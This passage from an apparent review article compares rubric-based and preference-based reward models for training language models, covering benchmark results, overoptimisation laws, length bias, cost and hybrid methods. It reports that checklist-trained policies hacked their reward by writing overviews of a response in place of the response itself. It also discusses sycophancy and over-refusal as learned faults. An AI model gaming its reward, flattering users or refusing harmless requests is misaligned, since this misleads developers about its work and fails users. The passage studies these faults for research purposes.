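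| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |

Only checklists improved the policy on all five benchmarks. They came first on three, but those three test whether a response meets stated constraints, which is close to what a checklist measures. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which compare general answers, the Skywork reward model produced a better policy than checklists did. The claim that checklists are better than reward models therefore holds for following detailed instructions but not for conversation in general.

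The checklist grader was much larger than either reward model, which could have given it an advantage. Size doesn't explain the whole result, because training with the same grader but no checklist made the policy worse on four of the five benchmarks. The result also depended on the starting model. With a base model that had no instruction training, checklists raised the FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but training the same model to imitate chat data raised it further, to 55.8.

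Policies trained with checklists also hacked their reward early on, sometimes writing an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues then added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and suit its context.

The reward models were also better at predicting preferences. Skywork chose the preferred response 89.9% of the time on the difficult chat section of RewardBench and 93.0% on the safety section, compared with 80.7% and 71.4% for the checklists. Skywork's greater accuracy did not make the policy trained with it better at following constraints, so a benchmark of judgements is a poor substitute for training a policy. This limits what other comparisons show. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that rubric-based judgements beat strong preference reward models on four such benchmarks. *C2* (2026) compared a rubric-based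 judge with a reward model that reasons before choosing, using equal computing power, but this test also measured judgements.

### Mathematics with the same policy

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with several kinds of reward. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks. "Easy" training problems have answers that a program can check reliably, and "hard" ones do not.

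| Reward | Answer key used | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Yes | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Preference reward model | No | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Language-model judge | Yes | 40.9 | 43.2 |
| Language-model judge | No | 41.2 | 43.4 |

The program did better than the preference reward model when it could parse the answers and lost that advantage when it could not. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found a similar pattern with another policy. On problems with mostly numerical answers, training with a program gave an average score of 28.7 and training with a strong grader gave 30.5. When the answers were complex expressions, such as matrices or piecewise functions, the scores were 16.3 with the program and 31.8 with the grader.

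The judge in the RLLM experiment did best in all four comparisons, but it had advantages over the reward model. The judge had 32 billion parameters, four times as many as the reward model, and the researchers had trained it on responses from the policy used in the experiment, with a stronger model's verdicts as the correct answers. The result is good evidence for using a capable judge, but it doesn't show whether rules or human preferences are the better basis for judging responses.

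### Qualities that are hard to state

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics miss qualities that are easier to recognise than to describe, such as the judgement in a legal memo. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality, by asking for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision, nuance and other qualities. Fifty-one lawyers then evaluated the answers, scoring each one with an expert-written rubric on some tasks and comparing answers in pairs on others.

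In individual comparisons, the lawyers preferred the answer from the higher quality level 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time. The difference was much larger after the researchers combined all the judgements on each task into a ranking. Rankings from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for rankings from rubric scores. Comparing a pair took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring one answer took 4.7 minutes.

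The rubrics often failed to separate the answers. About three quarters of comparisons between two quality levels on a single criterion were ties. For example, a rubric can require a memo to mention a clause, and all three versions of the memo might mention it with very different levels of insight.

Length complicates this result, because the better answers were usually longer. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to reverse the length difference, and lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The researchers estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the original preference advantage over chance. Removing that share of the advantage would lower the 66.9% to about 55.7%, slightly above the rubrics' 54.2%. This comparison is rough, because length may have helped the rubric scores too. Removing the entire length effect may also be wrong, since a careful legal answer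 often needs more words.

The study tested people's evaluations and did not train a policy. Its rubrics came from an existing benchmark and were not written to measure the differences the researchers had created. Rubrics written for those differences might have done better, but a developer would have to know which differences to look for.

### Overoptimisation of preference reward models

The classic study of this problem is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. This let them track the gold reward while they optimised a policy against a proxy. The gold reward rose, reached a peak and then stalled or fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed

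$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \quad \text{where } d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The distance $d$ measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to zero at about 148.

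Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fitted the win rates of policies trained directly on preference pairs, as in DPO. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

More preference data helps, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons with a drift of $K$:

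$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise the limit. If $p$ is 0.5, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the part of the limit that depends on the data by about 40%. A developer should therefore allow more drift when there is more data, but not in proportion to the data.

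Experiments tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Across all settings, the predicted growth with $M$ explained about 95–99% of the variation in the best gold reward. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, and they used no human judgements.

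Some researchers see overoptimisation as a reason to switch to rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) calls single-number rewards "structurally inadequate" and cites the proof in *Chasing the Tail* that errors about the best responses matter most. But that proof applies to any proxy reward, including a rubric score, and most rubric rewards also become a single number before the training algorithm uses them. Wang and colleagues describe human preferences, AI feedback and program checks as all being lossy summaries of what developers want.

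Rubric rewards also show a rise and fall in practice, as in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. In AutoRule's longer runs, adding inferred rules to a preference reward model seemed to delay the decline. These studies used different policies and judges, so they can't show which kind of reward withstands more training.

### Length and flattery

The most familiar faults of preference reward models are rewarding long answers and flattery. Wang and colleagues attribute both faults to surface features that remain when a model has to summarise many qualities in one number. Good answers are often long and polite, and length and politeness are easier to learn than accuracy.

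A small bias in the data can become a strong habit in the policy. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 57% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the longer one a lead of $\ln(0.57/0.43) \approx 0.28$. A policy that maximises this reward with a KL coefficient of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by

$$e^{0.28/0.1} \approx 17$$

If the starting model wrote the two answers equally often, the trained policy would write the longer one about 94% of the time.

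In the checklist study, training with Skywork raised the policy's ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 11.3 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 5.3. Checklists showed a smaller gap, with gains of 2.7 and 0.9 points. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, rubric training nearly tripled the length of responses. But when Rao and Callison-Burch used rubrics to train a small model to follow instructions, its responses became 33% shorter. The effect on length seems to depend more on what the criteria reward than on whether the reward uses written rules.

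Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is harder to correct than length bias because it depends on what the user believes. Suppose a user shares a business plan with an obvious flaw, and one response praises the plan while another points out the flaw. An annotator who misses the flaw or prefers a pleasant reply may choose the praise, and the label won't record why. A developer can count words to adjust for length, but has no similarly simple way to measure undeserved agreement.

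A written rule can address flattery directly, for example by requiring the response to identify the main flaw in a user's plan. The rule works only if the grader can find the flaw and doesn't favour agreeable answers. Closer agreement with existing reward models doesn't necessarily make a rubric better. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) found that, for Gemma and Qwen models, a rubric-based reward agreed with several preference reward models about as well as they agreed with one another. The paper warns that closer agreement could mean copying their faults, such as sycophancy.

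### Cost, revision and whose judgement counts

The practical differences depend on how a developer applies the rules. The table compares a typical preference reward model with a grader that applies written rules during training.

| | Preference reward model | Grader with written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human work | Many comparisons of responses | Writing rules and labelling a smaller set to test the grader |
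| Computing cost | One quick score per response | Often a separate verdict for each rule |
| Changing the standard | Correct or collect labels, then retrain | Edit the rule, then retest the grader |
| Explaining a score | Difficult, because the criteria are in the weights | Possible for each rule, if the grader follows it |
| Hard-to-state qualities | Covered if annotators notice and value them | Missed unless a rule or the grader captures them |
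| Source of the judgement | Annotators and the authors of their instructions | Authors of the rules and developers of the grader |

Rules can save human time but use much more computing power. In the checklist study, grading took about 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, while training each policy took about three hours. The grader scored each item 25 times, and the system averaged the scores. Using five scores per item cut grading to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, but results on difficult constraints became less consistent.

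Rules are also usually faster to revise than human labels. Mu and colleagues had to review human labels every week, clarify the instructions and sometimes discard data. When they improved a grader's prompt, the change applied immediately to every response. Both approaches needed several rounds of correction, since a short rule can be as ambiguous to a grader as an instruction is to an annotator.

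Transparency is a clearer advantage of rules. If a rubric reward favours a bad legal memo, a developer can read the grader's verdict on each criterion and find the one responsible, whereas pairwise choices show only which memo was preferred. But the developer can't tell from the verdicts why the grader marked a vague criterion as met, or which criteria the rubric is missing.

Human labels may not represent the public's values. In OpenAI's trial, the annotators followed detailed guidelines, so both rewards expressed the company's safety policy. Replacing the annotators with a grader still removed people who might have noticed a mistake in that policy. Mu and colleagues warn that this reduces human supervision and can magnify a language model's biases. They suggest combining rules with human data. Some preference datasets, such as UltraFeedback, also contain little human judgement.

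### Combining rules and preferences

A developer can combine rules and preferences because where the standard comes from and what scores the policy during training are separate decisions. Constitutional AI starts with written principles but trains a preference reward model to score the policy. AutoRule turns past preferences into rules for a grader. The checklist method uses written criteria to create preference pairs.

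The simplest hybrid adds the two scores, as Rule Based Rewards do. Mu and colleagues suggest that a reward for essays could use a rule against slang and leave overall coherence to human comparisons. They also added rules to a reward model trained on human safety labels to test whether this would correct its faults. In the medium-sized policy, the addition corrected most of the over-refusal, raising the share of harmless requests answered from 75.3% to 91.7%. However, the share of safe responses fell from 99.3% to 96.2%, and the proportion of hard refusals in the ideal style fell from 93.8% to 83.5%.

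Preferences can also help where a rubric gives too many ties. *LexReward* (2026) uses rubric scores on Chinese legal questions to create preference pairs, then trains reward models on those pairs. These models can give different scores to responses that the rubric scored the same. But the finer distinctions come from patterns in the training pairs, and no written criterion accounts for them. A developer would also need to check that the pairs cover every important rule, because a rule could otherwise be lost, as one was in OpenAI's first set of safety labels.

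Other hybrids use preference labels to improve the use of rubrics. C2 creates one helpful and one misleading rubric for each pair of responses and uses both to train a judge. Rezaei and colleagues compare pairs of responses during training to find criteria that the rubric lacks.

A hybrid may contain a rubric that contributes very little. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) found that the judge in Rubric-ARM, which learns from preference labels, performed better alone than with the rubrics written for it. The judge's accuracy evidently came from what it had learned elsewhere, even though its explanations might look like those of a rule-based system. Rerunning a hybrid without its rubric is a simple way to test whether the written rules affect the reward.
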